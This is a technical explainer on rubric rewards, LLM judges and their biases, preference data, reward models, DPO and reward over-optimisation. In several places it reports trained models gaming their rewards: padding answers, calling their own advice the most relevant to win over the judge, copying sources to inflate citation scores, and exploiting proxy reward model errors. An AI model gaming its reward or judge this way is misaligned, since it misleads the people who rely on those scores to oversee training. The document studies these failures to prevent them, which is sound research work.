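| Explains how to rest, cool and raise the ankle | +2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Says to see a doctor if it isn't improving after a week | +2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions a suitable painkiller | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rules out a fracture without asking whether the person can walk | −3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
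| Reward | | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The reward is the sum of the weights of all the criteria the answer meets, divided by the highest possible sum:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / (sum of the positive weights)

Here wⱼ is a criterion's weight and cⱼ is the judge's mark. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) use this version in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, and an answer that earns only penalties scores below zero. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) phrase penalties positively, as in "avoids misinformation", and divide by the sum of all the weights. They point out that a verifier for short answers is a rubric with one criterion.

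The short answer in the example is 60 words long. The long one is 600, with paragraphs on ankle anatomy and choosing a painkiller, and the advice about X-rays comes near the end. Someone who may have a broken bone would be better off with the short answer, but the long one scores higher because it mentions one more thing. GRPO can enlarge this difference. If two short answers score 0.9 and two long ones score 1.0, dividing by the standard deviation of 0.05 gives the long answers an advantage of +1.00 and the short ones −1.00, the same as for right and wrong answers in an evenly split group.

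### Training on rubric scores

Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o and o3-mini write criteria for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, usually with a reference answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on these questions with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per question and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one version, the judge marked each criterion and the training code added up the weighted marks. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10.

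The single mark based on a rubric worked best. Compared with a judge that gave a mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric, it produced relative gains in the trained model's score of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

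The HealthBench gain may be inflated, because GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward during training and also graded the test. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so it resembles the training task. GPQA-Diamond has answer keys, so the 7% gain there is better evidence that the model learned something general.

### Revising the rubric during training

Rezaei and colleagues found signs that rubrics reward length. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on human-written rubrics and tested it on AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares its answers with those of another model. Its win rate rose from 30.0% to 46.4%. The length-corrected win rate barely changed, going from 28.2% to 28.0%, so the gain on this benchmark seems to have come mostly from longer answers.

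A rubric's author could add a penalty for padding, but can't easily foresee every bad habit a model will pick up. Rezaei and colleagues cite a case in which a model learned to describe its own advice as the most relevant, which often convinced the judge. In Gunjal and colleagues' tests, removing the penalty criteria left the trained model's score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that the model that wrote these criteria couldn't predict which mistakes mattered.

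Rezaei and colleagues therefore write some of the criteria during training. At each step, the current model and an earlier version answer the same question. Another model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs of answers, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into criteria. After it removes duplicates, about eight new criteria join the human-written ones. One of the new criteria penalised answers that list too many things.

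The comparison used either the original model or the one from the previous step. With the original model, the win rate on AlpacaEval rose to 54.0% and the length-corrected rate to 31.5%. With the previous step's model, they rose to 55.0% and 30.4%. Because the length-corrected rate also rose, the new criteria did more than make responses longer. On GPQA-Diamond, the better of the two scored 38.1%, compared with 36.2% for the fixed rubrics, a difference of only about four of the test's 198 questions.

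*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to research reports, which the model writes by searching the web and citing what it finds. GPT-4.1 uses search results to write initial criteria that apply throughout training. At each step, GPT-4.1 adds criteria based on the latest answers, including penalties for habits such as copying a source word for word to improve the citation score. The training code drops any added criterion on which all the answers get the same mark and keeps those on which the marks vary most. Adding criteria in this way raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points over using the initial criteria alone.

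Dropping criteria that every answer meets loses no training signal under GRPO. But the criteria that separate answers best aren't always the most important ones. A team should keep a criterion that requires a safety warning even if every answer now includes one, because the model could later stop giving it. The permanent criteria in DR Tulu partly protect against this.

Two later methods train the model that writes the rubrics alongside the model that answers the questions. Another reason to do so, according to *EvoRubrics* (2026), is that a fixed rubric may be so strict early in training that all the answers get similarly low scores. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) divides the updates between the two models according to how informative the rewards are.

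### The expert work behind HealthBench and GDPval

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) shows how much expert labour a large set of rubrics requires. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 health conversations. Gunjal and colleagues report that it has 48,000 criteria. Once physicians have written the criteria, a model judge can mark any number of answers without the physicians' help.

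To test the judge, physicians also marked a sample of answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks across 29,511 cases, each consisting of one criterion applied to one answer and usually marked by two physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and OpenAI's judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

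Little of the disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians explain 2.4% of the variation in marks, differences between criteria explain 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% is specific to the case. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. A team can reduce disagreement slightly by supplying the missing details, but such gaps explain only about 3% of the variation.

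OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on office work in 44 occupations and grades them using comparisons instead of rubrics. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, and each task went through about five expert reviews. Experts in the occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's, without labels showing which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. For the 220 published tasks, the team collected three attempts per model and three expert opinions on each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. That could take about 2,000 hours of expert time, though experts sometimes ranked several pieces of work at once.

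OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, compared with 70.8% agreement between experts. A verdict counts as 1 if the model wins, 0.5 if it ties and 0 if it loses, and agreement is 1 minus the difference between two verdicts. A grader that called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50%. The automated grader was 15.7 points above that level, and the experts were 20.8 points above it. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts, and they excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't assess them reliably.

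### Measuring a judge

Percentage agreement is easy to understand but can make a useless judge look good. Physicians marked 77.0% of the HealthBench criteria in Borgohain and Mariathas's data as met. A judge that marked every criterion as met, without reading anything, would agree with them 77% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement one would expect if both parties kept their usual shares of "met" and "not met" but assigned them at random. Suppose a judge and a physician each mark the same 100 criteria:

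| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician: met | 68 | 9 | 77 |
| Physician: not met | 9 | 14 | 23 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

They agree on 82 of the 100. By chance they would agree on 0.77 × 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.23, or about 65%. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.49, compared with zero for the judge that always marks "met".

HealthBench uses another statistic, macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two marks so that the rarer mark counts as much as the common one. For each mark, F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). For "not met", TP is the number of criteria that both the judge and the physician mark "not met", FP the number that only the judge does, and FN the number that only the physician does. In the table, F1 is 0.88 for "met" and 0.61 for "not met", so macro F1 is 0.75. The judge that always marks "met" gets 0.44. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1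 had a macro F1 of 0.709 as a judge.

Whether such a number is good depends on how well experts agree with each other. If two physicians disagree in 22.5% of cases and each marks 77% of criteria as met, their kappa is about 0.36. The judge in the table agrees with a physician better than a second physician would. Requiring a kappa of 0.8 from a judge on this task would demand more agreement than the experts have with each other.

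*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) turns this comparison into a rule. Three senior physicians independently marked 159 answers, and the paper calculates each physician's macro F1 against the shared judgment of the other two, with a fourth physician settling disagreements. The automated grader passes if it does at least as well as the lower quartile of the three, or if the 95% confidence interval of its macro F1 includes their average. The second condition is easier to meet with a small sample, because the interval is wider. A stricter rule would require the whole interval to lie above some minimum.

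In spring 2026, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes) tested 21 judges from nine providers. The table shows six of them. MT-Bench contains human preferences between chatbot answers, while JudgeBench contains pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. Position bias is how far one position's share of wins departs from half when the judge sees each pair in both orders.

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | Position bias |
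|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 0.486 | 0.545 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.083 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.192 |

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51 on MT-Bench to chance. But on a two-way choice with balanced labels, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, because their agreement figure excludes pairs that people called a tie.

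A judge model's rank can change greatly from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Judges that match people's preferences about equally well can differ greatly in how often they recognise a correct answer. A team choosing a judge should therefore test it on the team's own tasks and compare its marks with those of the team's own experts.

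### Biases and remedies

**Order.** A judge that compares two answers may favour the one in a particular position. With Qwen 3 8B, one position won about 69% of the time. Newer and larger models are generally less biased, but GPT-5.4 is far more biased than Claude Opus 4.6. Repeating the same question doesn't reveal the problem, because Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two most biased judges, were highly consistent when asked again. The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes. This doubles the number of judgments.

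Studies from 2026 conflict on whether length sways judges. Norman and colleagues report a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured the preference for padded versions of answers, with zero as neutral. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) slightly preferred the shorter version. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that also handle images and found them more vulnerable to length than to order.

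The padded pairs are better evidence because they separate length from content. In ordinary pairs, the longer answer often contains more useful information, so even a fair judge should prefer it somewhat more often. Correlations so close to zero are therefore suspicious. They could arise if Norman and colleagues recorded which position won but not which answer was longer, since showing each pair in both orders would then cancel out any preference for length. A team can run its own padding test by adding empty sentences to good answers and checking whether their scores rise.

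**Style.** Few recent measurements separate style from content. Style can be part of the job. The GDPval experts took layout and formatting into account, and Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on these. Style becomes a bias when it earns points the content doesn't deserve, as with the model that praised its own advice. One test is to rewrite an answer in several styles without changing its facts. Criteria that require specific facts also make the judge less likely to be swayed by style.

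Patwardhan and colleagues found that their GPT-5-based grader agreed less with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models, and they suggest that it favours work from its own model family. But experts also agreed less with each other about more capable models, whose work is harder to tell from a professional's.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to separate self-preference from quality. They had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 of 200 ready-made story elements, 30 times. The models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one. Because the models selected sentences rather than writing them, their writing style couldn't identify them.

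Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated its selections among the best. Chae and colleagues adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness, and removed two judges that barely distinguished between selections. The average self-preference effect was then 0.003 points.

Authorship labels had a clearer effect. Judges rated a selection about 0.4 points higher on average when the prompt called it their own than when it attributed the same selection to another language model, regardless of who had made it. All ten judges showed this bias. Removing any information about authorship is an easy remedy. The experiment can't rule out that judges prefer their own prose, so it still makes sense to have a judge from another model family check a sample of the scores.

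### One score, separate marks or a comparison

An overall score needs the fewest judgments, but judges often use only a small part of the scale. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores for every quality they rated. This makes it more likely that all the answers in a GRPO group get the same score, which gives no training signal. Developers also can't tell from an overall score why one answer lost, so it is hard to find out what the judge is rewarding.

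Marking each criterion separately makes errors easier to trace. A person can check whether an answer mentions an X-ray without deciding how good it is overall. On every benchmark in Rezaei and colleagues' experiments, human-written rubrics with separate marks beat an overall score given without a rubric. But the total depends on how the criteria are weighted, and separate marks don't capture how well the parts of an answer fit together. This may be why Gunjal and colleagues got better results when the judge gave a single mark after reading all the criteria. They note that fixed weights are easier to interpret but can be brittle.

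Comparing two answers doesn't require a fixed scale and can reveal small differences between good answers. It also works when nobody can list in advance what makes an answer good, as with many GDPval tasks. But the number of requests grows quickly with the number of rollouts. A judge can score 16 rollouts in 16 requests, even if it marks each one on eight criteria, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 240. Teams can reduce this by comparing each rollout with one reference answer, or by using comparisons to train a reward model.

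For training, a reasonable starting point is to give each response an overall mark based on a question-specific rubric, and to mark each criterion separately on a sample of responses to see what drives the scores. Comparisons between responses are more useful for checking whether experts prefer work with higher rubric scores.

### Do experts still need to write the criteria?

If a judge can recognise a good answer by itself, asking experts to write thousands of criteria may waste their time. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, a conference talk, claims that rubrics revised during training outperform fixed human-written ones. *EvoRubrics* goes further, claiming that a model and its evaluator can provide a useful training signal without external supervision. But Rezaei and colleagues' work, also from Scale AI, added new criteria to human-written rubrics, so its results don't show what would happen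 without the human-written ones.

In a direct comparison, Rezaei and colleagues found human-written rubrics better than o3-mini's on seven of nine measures. o3-mini's rubrics were ahead by less than half a point on the other two, GPQA-Diamond and the length-corrected AlpacaEval score. Two of the nine measures scored answers against other human-written rubrics from the same collections, which probably favoured the human-written rubrics.

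Gunjal and colleagues trained models on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall score against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by o3-mini, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by o3-mini, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model given a reference answer could write rubrics as useful as the physicians'. Without the reference answer, the score fell by about 4 points. So expert knowledge still helped, but it could come from an answer instead of a list of criteria. Writing or approving one good answer may take an expert less time than writing and weighting ten criteria.

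Searching can supply some of that knowledge too. In the DR Tulu experiments, Shao and colleagues got an average of 56.7 with fixed criteria based on search results and 55.6 with criteria that the model wrote from memory. When they replaced GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini with the much weaker Qwen3-8B to write the criteria and judge the answers, the trained model's average fell only from 59.6 to 58.3, still well above the 53.9 it had before reinforcement learning.

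A good rubric can also partly make up for a weak judge. When Gunjal and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter judge, adding rubrics raised the trained model's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. The gain was smaller with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, from 25.3% to 27.9%, but smaller still with two judges of intermediate size, so it isn't clear whether rubrics help less as judges get stronger.

Using a stronger model as the judge doesn't settle which qualities matter most, such as whether an answer about an ankle should be brief or thorough. The stronger model may also miss errors in specialist work. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) describes an automatic method for improving rubrics and acknowledges that the model it relies on can misjudge answers that model can't verify, such as complex code. All the training experiments that made a direct comparison used o3-mini or older models to write the rubrics, so newer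 models may write better ones.

A team can test whether model-written rubrics can replace expert-written ones on its own tasks by having experts and a model write rubrics for the same 100 questions, then scoring the same answers with both sets. If the model's rubrics rank the answers as experts do in direct comparisons, the experts' time is better spent writing reference answers and checking the judge.

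## Collecting preference data and training reward models

A reward model, trained on comparisons between answers, can grade work that nobody can write a good rubric for. But people typically disagree on 20% to 30% of comparisons, and the reward model's scores become less reliable as training changes the answers it grades.

### From prompts to comparisons

The prompts should resemble the requests the model will receive. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, used prompts that came mostly from people using earlier versions of the model. About 57% of these user prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas, and only about 18% were the classification and question-answering tasks that public collections favour. A reward model trained on the wrong mix may do well on held-out comparisons from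 the same collection but badly on real requests. Ouyang and colleagues also limited each user to 200 prompts and never split one user's prompts between training and testing, because similar prompts in both would have made the test too easy.

The team next samples at least two answers to each prompt, preferably from the model it is about to train, since these contain the mistakes that model makes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a public Nvidia data set of 40,476 comparisons, each between answers from two different models drawn from a pool of 17. This variety makes the data useful to many teams, but a reward model could learn to recognise the stronger models' style instead of judging the answers. A team can test for this by measuring accuracy on pairs where the same model wrote both answers.

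Guidelines tell annotators which qualities matter. For code, Wang and colleagues asked annotators to consider whether the comments were sufficient and the style was conventional. If the guidelines leave out something important, annotators may agree with each other and still reward the wrong thing. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined whether people prefer answers that validate the user. The more validating answer often won in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from users of a public website, and in HH-RLHF, an early set of human comparisons. It often lost in a newer set, Community Alignment, so human feedback doesn't always teach a model to flatter people. The paper attributes the difference between the datasets partly to how each project collected its labels.

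Annotators can also rank several answers at once, which produces more comparisons for the same amount of reading. Ouyang and colleagues showed annotators four to nine answers per prompt, and nine answers make 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, because it was trained on each answer up to eight times. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same update. The label format also affects how much information each prompt provides. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that the Community Alignment data set records only the best of four answers, so the order of the other three is unknown and only three pairs are usable. Scoring all four answers from 1 to 100, as in the PRISM data set, gives up to six pairs and also shows how large each difference is.

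Several people should judge each pair of answers so that the team can detect mistakes. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, three to five annotators scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero option. Suppose five people give 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3. The filter keeps the three closest scores, 2, 2 and 1, and rounds their average to 2. It drops the pair if those three scores differ by more than 2 points, or if any annotator considered neither answer valid. The average of 1, 1 and −1 rounds to zero, and the reward model isn't trained on such ties.

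Annotators from different companies may use the same scale differently. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators managed by Scale AI mostly gave clear preferences of 2 points, while those managed by Translated, who judged the multilingual prompts, gave more scores near a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may train annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the answers were closer in quality. Plotting each company's scores separately before training reveals such differences.

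### Agreement and the accuracy it allows

Three 2026 papers report newer agreement figures. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* covers long research reports, *LegalRewardBench* covers legal questions, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* covers how a chatbot uses what it remembers about a person.

| Source | Who judged the same pair | Agreement |
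|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labellers who produced the training data | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Other labellers, who produced none of it | 77.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | At least three annotators, after filtering | Weighted kappa of 0.89 |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | Three experts for each of 5,651 pairs | 71.4% (kappa of 0.43) |
| *LegalRewardBench* | Double-blind check of 5% of 1,331 pairs | About 80% |
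| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same person, three days later | 68.0% |

The kappa of 0.89 isn't evidence that Nvidia's annotators agreed much more than the others, because the filter had already removed the outlying scores and the most disputed pairs. Weighted kappa also penalizes small disagreements less than large ones.

When people repeated a comparison, they chose the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time if they had called it "slightly better". This suggests that some apparent disagreement between people comes from individuals being inconsistent. The test involved only ten people and 75 comparisons, so the true overall rate of consistency could be from about 57% to 79%. The researchers used only the "much better" pairs to test their models.

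Disagreement among annotators limits how accurate even a perfect reward model can appear. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. The best a model can do is always predict A, which matches a randomly chosen annotator 80% of the time. Two random annotators agree only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, so their agreement rate understates the model's maximum accuracy. If the test label is the majority vote of three annotators, that maximum rises to about 90%.

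*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats its human agreement rate of 71.4% as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of models trained on its labels, and its own model reached 65.7%. That bound is correct only if everybody agrees on some pairs and people choose at random on the rest. If every pair is equally disputed, the upper bound for predicting one person's choice is about 83%. For InstructGPT's labellers, the same calculation gives an upper bound between 73% and 84%. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the labellers' choices 72.4% of the time, so they may have been close to the upper bound or more than ten points below it. A team can narrow this range by having ten or more people judge the same few hundred pairs.

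### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 statistics paper, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The training loss for one comparison is −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer). Suppose the reward model gives the short answer about the sprained ankle a score of 1.5 and the long one 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that 73% of people prefer the short answer. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator preferred the short answer and 1.31 if they preferred the long one.

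| Score difference | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring answer | Loss if the annotator agrees | Loss if the annotator disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Each comparison changes the difference between the two scores in proportion to the probability the reward model gave to the opposite choice. If the short answer scores 1 higher, the model gives it a 73% chance of being chosen. A vote for the short answer then widens the difference in proportion to 0.27, and a vote for the long one narrows it in proportion to 0.73. These changes cancel out when 73% of votes go to the short answer, so the difference settles where the model's prediction matches the annotators' split.

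A reward model's training loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero.

Training a reward model for too long is a common mistake. Accuracy on held-out comparisons falls while the training loss keeps improving, so developers have usually made only one pass through the data. But in *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that eight of their 18 best reward models had made two passes, so it is better to check held-out accuracy than to follow a fixed rule.

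### When annotators want different things

A single score can't distinguish uncertainty from a conflict of values. Suppose 60% of annotators always want brief medical advice and 40% always want a full explanation. The reward model learns a difference of about 0.4 in favour of brief answers, the same as if every annotator chose brief answers 60% of the time. It predicts the 60–40 split accurately, but training against its score favours brief answers even for the 40% who want full explanations.

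In some cases, no set of scores fits the votes. Imagine three equal groups that rank answers A, B and C as follows:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

If two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, the best-fitting scores are all equal, so the reward model predicts an even split for each pair.

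Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups to test how well reward models predict the preferences of people outside the training data. Models trained on four groups predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups in the training data. The drop is small, but all the labellers came from a team of about 40 contractors who had passed the same screening test. The researchers acknowledge that their method trains models to follow the preferences of a specific group rather than human values in general.

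If a team discards every pair on which annotators differ strongly, the remaining data will look consistent and the reward model will seem accurate, even if groups of annotators want different things. A team should therefore record who made each choice and calculate accuracy separately for different groups. PRISM and Community Alignment make this possible by including extensive information about the annotators. If the groups do want different things, collecting more votes of the same kind will only measure the disagreement more precisely. The team can instead ask users which kind of answer they prefer or give the reward model information about the user.

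### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO as a way to avoid training a separate reward model, starts from the goal of earning a high reward without drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. If β is the strength of the drift penalty, the model that best achieves this goal gives an answer y the probability

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

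Here π_ref(y) is the answer's probability under the reference copy, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Z would be impractical to calculate, because it is a sum over every possible answer. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation that avoids it. Solving the equation for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The Bradley–Terry loss then contains only probabilities that the two copies of the language model can supply:

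loss = −log σ(β [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))])

Here σ(x) means 1 / (1 + e^−x), and π is the model being trained. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the chosen answer e⁵ (about 148) times more likely and the rejected one less likely by the same factor. The bracket equals 10, so the reward difference is 1 and the predicted preference is 73%, as in the earlier example. A factor of 148 is moderate for a whole answer, because over 200 tokens it requires each token to become about 2.5% more likely on average.

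DPO is simpler to run, but ordinary DPO learns only from answers already in the data set, whereas a reward model can score the new answers that a language model produces during reinforcement learning. DPO also has the problem of conflicting values, because it assumes one reward for each answer.

### Human and AI labels

A language model can label far more pairs than people can. Nvidia's data set took more than 6,400 human annotators and contains over 120,000 retained judgments, each with a short written reason. Earlier data sets such as UltraFeedback used GPT-4 to label pairs instead. Wang and colleagues list several drawbacks: GPT-4 picked the better answer only 86% of the time on an established benchmark, it tends to favour its own writing, and OpenAI's terms limit some commercial uses of its labels. GPT-4 is old by now, but any reward model trained only on another model's labels can inherit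 that model's mistakes. AI labels may be consistent and still be biased, since the most biased judges in Norman and colleagues' tests were also consistent.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, combined human checks with model labels. They gathered 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, they repeated these steps eight times:

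1. People checked a small set of pairs, following written guidelines for each one. They could use search engines and language models but had to make the final decision.
2. The team trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on the pairs that people had checked.
3. For each checked pair, a program retrieved up to eight similar unchecked pairs, taking the most where the reward model had been wrong.
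4. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts.

The second stage needed no people. The program kept a pair if the reward model agreed with its existing label, and otherwise left the decision to language models. In another filter, a reward model trained only on human-checked pairs also had to agree with the label. This saves a great deal of work, but a mistaken label can survive if the reward models make the same mistake.

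Liu and colleagues measured what the human work added by comparing reward models' average scores on several benchmarks. Labels from language models alone raised the average by only 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-checked examples improved their labels enough to add 0.9 points.

How people checked the labels also made a large difference. The score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1 when they also had guidelines for each pair, and to 74.2 with the full procedure, which included search and AI assistance. The 0.4 gain from unaided people is too small to be clear progress, because reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 before anyone checked the labels. The experiment supports using people who have good instructions and time to verify claims, but it doesn't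 show that human judgment is always better than a model's. Some of the gain may have come from the AI tools people used, and newer language models may label better on their own.

Adding another 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the initial reward model. However, 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the previous best open one, which had 70 billion parameters. Reversing the labels of the 14 million rejected pairs and adding them to the training data raised the final average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the rejected labels were therefore probably backwards, not just noisy.

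### From benchmark scores to training results

A reward-model benchmark measures how often a reward model scores the better answer to a prompt above a worse one. The original *RewardBench* (2024) became the standard, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models. RewardBench also contained accidental clues. In its mathematics questions, for example, the right answers were in boxes and the wrong ones followed the heading "Answer", so a reward model could choose correctly from the format alone.

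*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. Usually, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. A separate set of questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, tests whether the reward model scores "red" above "green" even though both are correct.

Malik and colleagues first used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. The results correlated strongly (0.87) with the models' RewardBench 2 scores. They then used 17 reward models to train a language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with proximal policy optimization. The language model averaged 54.1 over nine tasks before this training, and DPO on the same preference data raised its average to 60.3. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but most of those that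 scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 did about as well as DPO, and a higher score within that range hardly helped.

Some reward models with top benchmark scores did much worse when used in training. They had been built from Llama 3.1 Instruct, not from a Tulu model, although both descend from the same pretrained Llama. Results also fell when a reward model's training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning. These mismatches matter less when a reward model only chooses among finished answers, perhaps because it doesn't change the model that writes them. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the method used to build a high-scoring reward model to one's own model and prompts, instead of downloading the reward model. The same caution applies to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which leads the RewardBench 2 ranking.

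### Over-optimisation

Even a well-matched reward model makes mistakes, and a language model trained against it for long enough will exploit them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton were the first to measure how the damage grows with further optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed more labels than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised against the proxies and used the gold model to measure whether the answers had really improved.

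The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimised model had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as its square root, the gold score followed these curves:

Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

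Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both formulas, α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy's mistakes cancel that gain. DPO also uses the symbol β, but for its drift penalty.

In Gao and colleagues' formula, the gold score for best-of-n sampling is d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. Choosing the best of 16 answers gives d = 1.35 and a gold score of 0.99. The gold score rises to 1.25 for the best of 1,000 answers but falls to 1.16 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it in an experiment with n up to 60,000.

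They give two main reasons for the shortfall. Some answers score well because of random errors in the proxy, so selecting for high scores also selects for these errors. This alone would slow progress but not reverse it. The reversal comes mostly from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops being useful.

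More comparisons raised the peak gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on the same data four times didn't help, but collecting four times as much did. A penalty for drifting from the starting model stopped training earlier without improving the gold score at a given distance from that model, although the researchers caution that this may depend on their settings.

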